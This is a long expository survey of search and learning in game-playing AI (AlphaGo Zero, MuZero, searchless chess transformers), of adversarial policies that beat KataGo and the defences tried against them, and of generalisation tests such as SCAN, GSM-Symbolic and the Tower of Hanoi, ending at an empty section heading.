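DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the program's single network. Its input is the current board position, the positions from the previous seven turns, and the colour to play. It has two outputs. The policy, p, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The value, v, is a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) that predicts the result for the player to move.

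The search builds a tree of possible continuations. For each move in the tree, it stores the network's probability P, the number of visits so far N, and the average value Q of the positions the move has led to. It repeats the first three stages below many times (1,600 times for each move played during training), then carries out the fourth.

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each step until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
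2. Expansion and evaluation: it adds that position to the tree and runs the network on it once, which gives a value and a probability for each possible next move.
3. Backup: it goes back along the path, adds one visit to every move on it and includes the new value in each average.
4. Play: it plays the move with the most visits. Early in its training games it instead draws a move at random, in proportion to the visits, to get more variety.

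The score in the selection stage is

Q + c · P · √ΣN / (1 + N)

where ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves from that position and c is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. Q is high for moves that have turned out well. The other term is high for moves that the network likes and the search has hardly looked at, and it shrinks as the visits to a move add up.

Suppose c is 1, and the search has visited move A ten times, move B once and no other moves. The square root of 11 is about 3.32.

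| Move | Q | P | N | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.6 × 3.32 / 11 = 0.18 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 × 3.32 / 2 = 0.17 | 0.72 |

The search tries B, although the network gave A six times B's probability. If the second look at B also gives 0.55, B's score drops to 0.67 while A's rises to 0.69, and the search goes back to A. If the second look gives 0.85, B's average rises to 0.70 and its score to 0.82, so the search stays with B. A few good results can thus outweigh the network's initial probabilities.

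### How the search trains the network

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, with a full search at every move. For each position it recorded the winner of the game, z (+1 or −1 for the player to move), and each move's share of the search's visits, π. Training then adjusted the weights, θ, to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, and the last discourages large weights. The middle term penalises the network for giving low probability to moves the search visited often. If the search ends with 1,200 visits to B and 400 to A, then π is 0.75 for B and 0.25 for A. With the network's original probabilities of 0.1 for B and 0.6 for A, the middle term is 1.85. It would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if the network's probabilities matched π.

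The updated network then goes back into the search, which becomes stronger and produces better games to learn from, and the cycle repeats (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). Each round is distillation, which means training a network to reproduce the outputs of another system, in this case the network's own search.

AlphaGo Zero's full training run took 40 days and 29 million games. A version trained for only three days, on 4.9 million games, beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. A person who played ten games a day for sixty years would play about 220,000, so AlphaGo Zero, though a hybrid by most definitions, is very far from learning from few examples.

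Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned about ladders only late in its training, although human beginners learn about them in their first lessons. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture some stones and the other keeps escaping by one step, in a zigzag that can cross the whole board. It is a simple rule that applies over any distance, so the delay fits Marcus's complaint that networks are slow to pick up rules of this kind. However, this is only one observation about one program, which also had a search to help it.

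### The Go network on its own

Silver and colleagues held a tournament at five seconds per move and entered the trained network both with and without search. Without search, the network played the move it rated most probable.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
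| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, give the formula for the expected score of player i against player j, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Removing the search lowers the rating by 2,130 Elo points, equivalent to an expected score of about 1 in 200,000. No one has played enough games to check this figure directly. It is estimated through a chain of opponents of intermediate strength, which assumes that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z by more. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) notes that this assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors. It can also fail in Go, where attackers have built players that lose to amateurs but beat KataGo, a superhuman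 Go program.

Smaller rating gaps are more reliable. AlphaGo Zero led AlphaGo Master by 327 points, which predicts a score of 87%, and it won 89 of 100 games in a match with longer thinking time. The safest conclusion from the 2,130-point gap is that search made an enormous difference. For comparison, using a newer type of layer in the network and merging two networks into one each added about 600 points.

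But the bare network was still strong. It was rated only 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, which implies an expected score of 37% against it. The network chose each move from a single evaluation of the board, whereas AlphaGo Fan, two years earlier, had needed two networks, a tree search and 176 graphics processors to reach its level.

### Chess without search

The most thorough attempt to replace search with a network is *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), which used 10 million chess games that people had played on Lichess. The chess program Stockfish estimated the chance of winning for every legal move in every position. At 50 milliseconds per move, the resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The researchers then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates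 from the position and the move. To play, the transformer rates each legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

The transformer solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where solving a puzzle meant finding the whole sequence of correct moves. Only 1.3% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so memorising positions cannot explain how well it did.

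In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. They suggest that the gap arises partly because people tend to resign lost positions, whereas programs play on and sometimes escape. Programs may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They add that people and programs rarely play each other, so the two ratings may not be on the same scale. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks because none of them has played at the slow time controls of serious tournaments.

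The transformer also had help from other software. When several moves all look completely winning, its predictions don't favour the quickest, and it can switch between plans until it loses the winning position. So in games against people and programs, Ruoss and colleagues checked whether its five best moves all had predicted chances above 99%. If Stockfish agreed, Stockfish chose among them, which means the "searchless" player used search in those positions. Ordinary code also checked for draws by repetition, which the network could not detect because its input didn't include earlier positions.

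The same study also rated the chess programs AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero with and without their search. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. "Policy" means playing the network's most probable move, and "value" means choosing the move whose resulting position the network rates best.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
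| AlphaZero, value alone | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value alone | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| 270-million-weight transformer, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move, its teacher | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search adds 478 Elo points to the better of AlphaZero's search-free players and 440 to Leela's. The transformer is 412 points weaker than its teacher, so its expected score against it is about 9%. These gaps are all much smaller than the one in Go. Part of the reason may be that 400 simulations is a small search and that strong chess players often draw, so the gaps don't show that chess needs search less than Go does.

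A single network can therefore learn much of what a search finds and apply it to positions new to both. Ruoss and colleagues take this as a sign that large transformers can approximate algorithms in general, rather than only recognise statistical patterns. However, Stockfish's search produced all 15.3 billion labels, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to do much better than that teacher.

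These results also don't show whether a larger network would close the remaining gap. In smaller models, adding layers while keeping the number of weights fixed helped only up to about 16 layers. In theory, a network's fixed depth limits what it can compute, which gives some reason to expect it to miss long combinations.

### Stronger networks in 2025 and 2026

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 191 million weights for Leela. Using its policy alone, it scored 2374, compared with 2299 on the same scale for the 2024 transformer, and needed about 1/56 as much computation per move. When it chose moves by their estimated value instead, it scored 2466. This network also learned from search, since its training data came from games in which Leela had examined about 600 positions per move.

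Part of the improvement came from fitting the network's design to chess. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token and has a component that learns how squares relate in a given position, for instance along a rook's lines of movement. In small test models, this component added 83 points over a standard design. The designers had built in some knowledge of chess, but as a soft preference rather than a symbolic rule.

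Leela's developers put the better network inside the search instead of replacing the search with it. This made Leela more than 100 points stronger, and it then won three computer tournaments against fields that included Stockfish. The strongest engines all still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* cites a rating list from April 2026 with Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444, on yet another scale.

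 For searchless play, the same 2026 paper has only the Lichess rating of 2895 to offer, which cannot be compared with those figures.

Miłosz and colleagues tested whether a network could do better by practising without a search than by imitating one. They had the new Leela network play against itself, with no search at any point, and rewarded it for wins. The best of many variants gained about 17 points, give or take 8, though luck probably accounts for some of the gain because it was the best of so many. Another version, trained only on puzzles, solved 96.8% of them, up from 93.9%, but became about 258 points weaker in games. The self-play training lasted only 2,000 steps, so a longer run might achieve more.

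Their tests of forced checkmates show that a network without search misses more mates as the mates get longer. Before the extra training, it found 99.9% of mates in one move, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. A program that searched every line to that depth would find all of them.

Ratings of these networks vary a great deal with the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) rates the 270-million-weight transformer at 2505, based on games against Stockfish, and the 136-million-weight version at 2584, although the original tournament rated the larger one higher. The same paper reports that a chess model called ChessLFM gained about 310 points from a search three moves deep, but needed 759 milliseconds per move instead of 24.

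Unfamiliar positions are a bigger problem. In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, but the rules are otherwise almost the same. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), the 270-million-weight transformer drops to near amateur level in this game. A search would still generate the legal moves from any starting position, but if it used the same network to judge them, it would repeat some of the network's errors.

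Removing the search is also becoming harder to define, because a network may have learned to look ahead on its own and still do so after the search that engineers wrote is switched off. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) presents DiffuSearch, a network that plans future moves internally without building a search tree. Researchers have also found signs of look-ahead inside Leela's network, a subject that *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines.

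### Paying for search in advance

A program can use computation for training before the game or for search during it. Jones measured how much of one can replace the other in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then had them play with searches of different sizes. On the 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times more computation needed about fifteen times less for search to reach the same playing strength, down to a search of a single position.

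At that rate, a network with a hundred times the training could match, by evaluating a single position per move, a less trained one that examines 225. Whether this reduces total computation depends on how much the program will play, because training happens once and search happens at every move. Ten times the training reduces the total only if the original program would have used more than about ten times as much computation for playing as for training.

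The result surprised Jones, who had expected that much less computation would be needed during play than in training to get the same improvement. A search has to solve only the position on the board, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet.

The same rate may not hold for other games. If it held for Go, which nobody has established, a network would need around 500 times the training to make up for a search of 1,600 simulations. Hex on a small board is simple enough for a conventional program to play perfectly, and training helps more in some games than in others. Ten times the training computation added about 500 Elo points in Hex, but the results of Neumann and Gros imply only about 220 for Connect Four and Pentago. Jones's networks had also all learned from a tree search of 64 positions per move, so he measured how much search can be moved from play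 into training, not how well a network plays when neither stage uses search.

### MuZero learns the rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal moves there and recognise the end of the game. In MuZero, DeepMind's next program, a network learned to do all three. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how three functions divide the work. The first turns the board into a list of numbers. The second takes such a list and a possible move, and predicts the next list and any immediate reward. The third uses a list to predict good moves and the likely winner. The lists need not describe a real board, as long as the predictions are accurate.

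MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It trained on sequences of only five hypothetical moves and on searches lasting about 0.1 seconds, but its play kept improving when it searched for up to ten seconds. It still received the legal moves in the actual position and the result of the game. It also kept the tree search, running 800 simulations per move in the board games. MuZero is thus an early example of the search over learned abstract representations that LeCun now calls for, although the moves in its tree are still discrete.

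Schrittwieser and colleagues also replaced MuZero's training method with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from rewards and needs no search. They tested this version on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, keeping the network's size and the amount of training the same. It learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. This doesn't isolate the effect of search, because the learning target changed too. But in another experiment, versions that trained with more simulations per move improved faster, which also suggests that search helps training. Even six simulations per move, fewer than the number of possible actions, were enough to learn to play well.

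Once training was over, search mattered much less in Atari games than in Go. MuZero played them well using its policy alone, and the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had by then absorbed the benefits of search, and that its predictions were less accurate in these games than in Go. In 2018, Marcus had offered the simpler explanation that most Atari games need only short-term tactics.

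Search can also make better use of limited data. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze searches old games again with the latest network, which gives it fresh training targets without new play. With 200 million frames of experience per Atari game, its median score was 731% of a human tester's, against 431% for the best earlier method that learned no model of the game. This partly supports the claim that hybrids need less data, but only where new play is hard to collect and computing power is plentiful.

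### Is tree search knowledge?

DeepMind and Marcus agree about what AlphaGo Zero contained but disagree about what counts as built-in knowledge. Silver and colleagues counted something as built-in knowledge of Go only if it would need replacing before the program could learn a different game of the same type. Tree search would not need replacing, so they didn't list it.

Marcus still counts the tree search as built in, because the program did not learn it. Linguists such as Noam Chomsky have long argued that people are born with machinery for handling tree structures, and Marcus finds it ironic that DeepMind, with its vast computing resources, could not master complex board games without building such machinery in. He also predicted that DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it removed more of the human knowledge. MuZero later proved him wrong about the rules by doing as well without being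 given them, but it still used a built-in tree search.

These results are consistent with the view of Sutton, who favours search as well as learning, and MuZero used essentially the same tree search for Go and for Pac-Man. They are harder to reconcile with the view that deep learning needs no help from symbols, because all the strongest networks described here learned from a search, either their own or Stockfish's, and all of them play better with a search than without. A defender of that view can answer that search is only a temporary aid to training, since so much of its benefit ends up in the weights. That answer is fair for chess, where a strong engine already existed to supply the labels, but in a field with no such engine, someone would first have to build one.

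Marcus cautions that success at Go, chess and shogi is evidence about two-player games with no hidden information and no chance, and that the same machinery may not suffice even for other games. This caution applies to his own side as well. Tree search also needs a manageable list of possible moves and a reliable way to judge where they lead, which is one reason researchers who have tried it on language models face a different problem.

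Marcus concedes that people probably learn to reason "if I go there, and you go there" from more basic abilities, and are not born with a game-tree search. If so, a learner can acquire search through experience, and engineers may not have to build it in. But he thinks the more basic abilities, such as a grasp of time, causes and other people's intentions, would still have to come from somewhere.

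## Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Ratings and tournament results measure how well a Go program plays on average against opponents trying to play well. They are a poor guide to the worst case, in which an opponent picks moves only because this particular program answers them badly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) tested the worst case on KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo combines a network with a tree search. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network alone plays like a weak professional, and that KataGo is superhuman when it searches more than 128 positions per move.

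### Training a player to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's weights and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary started from random weights and had a much smaller network than KataGo's. Like any player, it could place stones or pass. Its only special access was to KataGo's network, which it could run on any position without seeing the weights.

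The adversary also used a tree search, usually of 600 positions per move. An ordinary Go program searches as if its opponent chose moves the same way it does. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could look for moves that KataGo in particular would answer badly.

An adversary that only played the strongest version of KataGo would lose every game and learn slowly, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions and moved it to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. In the longer of their two main training runs, they then increased KataGo's search step by step.

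### A rule that worked, and its side effect

A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules used in these tests, a few stray enemy stones inside an area can stop a player from scoring it. The first adversary secured one corner and left stray stones elsewhere. KataGo's network, playing without search, passed before capturing them and lost 99.9% of the games. At its last move, it predicted a win by 134 points on average, but it was about to lose by 86. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

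Human players would normally agree that the stray stones were dead, so some people suspected that KataGo was only following human custom. Wang and colleagues reply that they switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, and that KataGo had trained under the computer rules.

Two remedies stopped this attack. One was a very small search. The adversary could no longer win once KataGo examined 32 positions per move. When the search reaches the second pass, which ends the game, it uses the result given by the rules instead of the network's estimate.

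The other remedy was a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside territory the opponent can never take. With this rule, KataGo won all 1,000 test games against the adversary. It also kept nearly all its normal strength, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the version without the rule.

But the rule is wrong in one kind of position. Go sometimes produces a local standoff, called seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move may be to pass. In one such position, KataGo without the rule passes and wins by 8.5 points, but with the rule it has to play into the standoff and loses by 25.5. The researchers discovered this when another adversary learned to set up these standoffs. The passing rule is therefore evidence for both sides, because it completely fixed the fault it was designed to fix but introduced an unforeseen one.

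### The ring

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against KataGo with the passing rule. It found a different weakness, which KataGo has with or without the rule.

In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a whole group by occupying its last liberty. The adversary first places a small cluster of stones that looks hopeless. KataGo surrounds the cluster with stones that join into a closed ring. The adversary then slowly builds a wall outside the ring and fills the ring's liberties one by one.

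For most of this time KataGo can easily save the ring, often by capturing the cluster inside it, but it plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and that estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In one game the researchers annotated, the adversary began its encirclement at move 74, and KataGo could still have escaped until move 189. They thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found the escape.

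Apart from this trick, the adversary plays badly. Amateurs beat it, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A novice on the research team won against it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and it ranked as a beginner after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

People can learn the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy. Other superhuman programs have the same weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against either, and people have since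 used the strategy against several more programs.

### Why more search is not enough

KataGo does better against the ring attack when it searches more, but the improvement is slow.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% of 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

KataGo had the passing rule in the first two rows but not in the last two. The rule makes little difference, since KataGo lost 97.3% of games without it when searching 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer.

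Search helps so little because it relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Suppose KataGo's search tests a careless move by looking at 1,000 positions that could follow. In 990 of them the adversary has not yet captured the ring, and the network rates each at +0.98, a 99% chance of winning. The other 10 show the capture and score −1. The average is +0.96, so the careless move still looks excellent. Once the search finds the capture, it examines that line more often and the average falls. But finding the capture depends on the same mistaken network, which guides the choice of moves to examine.

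Wang and colleagues tested KataGo on ten positions in which it had its last chance to win. It chose a wrong move in all ten when it searched 1,600 positions, but chose correctly in eight when it searched 500,000. Those games came from an adversary that had trained only against small searches. The final adversary, which had trained against searches of up to 131,072 positions, set deeper traps. In the games it won when KataGo searched 10 million positions, the decisive mistake came about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. If a search tried ten moves at every turn, looking two moves further ahead would take a hundred times as much work.

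The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching a million positions per move, and let it search a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five.

### Three defences and their fresh attackers

In December 2022 David Wu, KataGo's creator, began starting about 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023 the old adversary lost all 400 games in one test against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

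*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a study by an overlapping team, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued and expanded. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which the defender learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved defender. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, to test whether the trouble with large rings arose because a convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods.

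All three defences held up well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each one.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games the new adversary won | Adversary's training compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, KataGo of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, KataGo of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
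| Arms race, against its own last adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Arms race, against an adversary from outside it | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure is high partly because it includes all the training that the adversary inherited from the original one, and partly because the transformer had trained only briefly. The additional training was about 73% of the transformer's own, so the attack still needed a fair amount of training relative to its target. But the result rules out convolution as the sole cause of the vulnerability. The researchers suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents with the same blind spots, though they can't exclude a weakness of deep learning in general. They also don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

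Alternating between finding attacks and training the program to resist them had some success. The low-compute adversary that won 81% of games at 512 positions won only 4% at 4,096. But the hardened program was weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the KataGo version it started from. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

Most of the successful new attacks still used a ring, but with a different size, position or interior. These differences hardly matter to a person, because the same simple defence works against all of them. The networks learned to handle the rings used in their training but still failed on new ones, which supports Marcus's complaint that networks don't reliably extend a rule beyond their training examples. Tseng and colleagues nonetheless think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might produce a fully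 robust program, since defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute.

Another adversary, trained with 6% of the compute used to train KataGo, won 91% of games without using a ring against the December 2023 KataGo searching 512 positions per move. It gets KataGo to give away two stones that KataGo can't recapture, because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

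These tests are harsh in one respect, because the adversary can train against a frozen program for as long as its trainers like, whereas a human champion who lost to a trick would look out for it in the next game. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning. But their standard for human-level robustness requires only that the program avoid game-losing blunders that an ordinary player would avoid, and none of the three defences tested met it.

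### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Later work has improved the networks but has not shown that the weakness is gone. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues' attack, the network reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. That is a large improvement, but it was measured on old games, and the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested also did well against old attacks.

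By the summer of 2026, volunteers had contributed more than 95 million training games to KataGo's public run, according to its training site, which also added a larger and stronger network in April 2026. That summer KataGo released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they misread complicated fights less often. The new design may not fix the ring problem, since the earlier transformer also lost games, and a fair test would need an adversary trained against the new networks. *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Go Magic's interview with KataGo's creator, still includes circular groups among the weak points of Go AI.

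A match in July 2026 indicates how strong KataGo is in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one after studying it for months. Shin had a two-stone head start in each game, and afterwards was not confident that he could win consistently even with that. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Pelrine, by contrast, had used the ring to beat a KataGo bot that started nine stones ahead. The bots and their settings differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the gap between them gives some idea of how far average and worst-case performance can diverge.

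### Would a rule for counting liberties help?

According to Wu, the ring problem arises because information travels around the ring inside the network, which can't detect when that information has returned to its starting point. The network therefore counts the same liberties several times and rates the ring as very safe. An ordinary program avoids this mistake by marking each stone it has visited. This method takes a few lines of code and works for groups of any shape, so the ring looks like an ideal case for a symbolic component.

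KataGo already has such a component. Wang and colleagues note that a hard-coded routine counts liberties and passes the counts to the network as input. A similar routine solved KataGo's problems with the long chases called ladders. The liberty counts did not prevent the ring attack, perhaps because nothing forces the network to use them. The network may also be miscounting something else, such as eyes, the separate empty spaces that a group encloses. A group with two eyes is safe from capture, so a network that counted one eye twice would make the same kind of error. Even a correct liberty count doesn't settle whether a ring will survive, because that also depends on the fights around it.

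A stronger rule could overrule the network's estimate, or force a deeper search whenever a ring has few liberties left. Neither team tested such a rule. Judging by the passing rule, it might well stop the attack it was written for, but researchers would still have to look for positions where it gives the wrong answer.

The experiments refute the claim that adding search to a network is enough to make it robust, but they don't show that networks are unable to judge such positions. In the passing attack, the adversary's small network had trained on those positions, unlike KataGo. It predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the games, and the adversary won 98.8%.

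Hand-written rules have a similar limit, because programmers can only write rules for weaknesses that somebody has noticed. Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their adversarial programs did.

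## Tests on longer and rearranged problems

Researchers who want to know how a network generalises often invent a small artificial task, because then they know exactly how each test item differs from the training items. They can't be sure of this with ordinary exams. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) note in *The Illusion of Thinking* that language models scored lower on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better on the 2025 one. Some of the 2024 problems may well have been in the models' training data. An invented puzzle is less likely to have appeared there. Its designer can also make it one step longer without changing the rules, and can check every answer with a short program.

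### Commands in a tiny language

The best-known test of this kind is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). It consists of about 20,000 commands in a very small version of English, each paired with the actions that carry it out, so "jump twice" is paired with JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which were commonly used for language at the time, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. They varied how they split the commands between training and testing.

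When the commands were split at random into training and test sets, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. When the networks were trained on commands that need at most 22 actions and tested on commands that need 24 or more, the best score was about 21%. In another version, the training data included "jump" only as a one-word command, but used other verbs in many combinations. The networks got about 1% of the longer "jump" commands right.

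Fodor and Pylyshyn would have predicted this, since a person who learns a new verb can immediately combine it with "twice". But the networks scored about 90% when "turn left" replaced "jump", because they had practised turning left as a step in many other commands, such as "walk left".

In 2023, Lake and Baroni overturned their own "jump" result with a standard transformer trained on many small invented languages. In each language, it had to infer the meanings of new words from a few examples and then combine those words. On a test with made-up words, it got about 82% right, compared with about 81% for 25 people, and its mistakes resembled theirs. With similar training, it got more than 99% of SCAN's "jump" commands right. It still failed on SCAN's longer action sequences, and Goodale and Mascarenhas later found further gaps in what it had learned.

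The 2018 failure therefore came from the training, not from neural networks as such. The transformer learned composition from a course of exercises that Lake and Baroni had designed to reward it, not from ordinary data. Marcus could fairly say that they built the ability in through the data instead of the program.

### Small kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by a team at Apple, several of whom also wrote *The Illusion of Thinking*, applied the same idea to school arithmetic. The team turned 100 word problems from a popular test into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. A pupil who understands a problem should do equally well on every version. Most models did somewhat worse when the numbers changed, although the best models' scores hardly dropped.

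A second change, adding an irrelevant remark to the problem, lowered scores more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is still 190, but several models subtracted the five. Such remarks reduced scores by up to 65%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to write a long chain of thought, lost about 17 points.

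The team did not test people, and some pupils would probably subtract the five too. It's also unclear whether a symbolic part would help. A calculator can add 44, 58 and 88, or any other numbers, correctly, but someone or something first has to read the problem and decide that the size of a kiwi doesn't matter. In a hybrid, the network would normally do this.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time, may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to rebuild the stack on another peg. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, but the method stays the same. The player moves all the disks except the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the others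 on top of it.

Shojaee and colleagues gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The models had to list every move without tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their scores fell to nearly zero with a few more. Versions of the same models without the long chain of thought failed sooner, but they did as well or better on the easiest puzzles.

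Two other findings looked worse for the models. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began writing shorter chains of thought, even though most of their allowance was unused. They also failed at about the same size when the prompt gave them the solution method and they only had to carry it out.

Critics objected that a list of thousands of moves is too long for a model to write. That is true of very large puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed sizes above 12 disks from a revised version. But eight disks need only 255 moves, and the first mistake typically came after about 40. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still struggled with puzzles of about eight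 disks or more. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that no output was cut off in its own version of the test.

The critics were right that River Crossing, another of the four puzzles, included cases with no solution. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be near another agent unless their own is present. With a boat for three, the puzzle can't be solved for more than five pairs, yet the original study marked models as failing on such cases. The revised version drops them, citing only a shift in "puzzle dynamics". When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used a boat for four, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in up to 200 moves. It did worst on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which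 have few solutions. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models they tested were already failing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

An accumulation of small random errors could explain the collapse. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the labels in random order to rule out memorised solutions. Accuracy fell as such an accumulation would predict. A person who makes one mistake per thousand moves on average would finish eight disks without error 77% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks 2% of the time. On a graph, this would look like a sudden loss of understanding, even though the person understands the puzzle equally well at every size.

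Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, treat an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching, even though their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi predicts such a drop for any solver with a fixed error rate. Their data are still useful. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and found sharp declines, often of more than 50%, so the problem did not end with the models of early 2025.

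A fixed error rate doesn't fully explain the collapse either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks, although it got past move 100 with ten. Shojaee and colleagues also made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token, which removes chance. It then failed at a slightly smaller size, eight disks, where it had previously solved 18% of the puzzles. Errors seem to become more frequent as the puzzle grows, and no published explanation of the collapse accounts for all of these observations.

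### Letting the models write code

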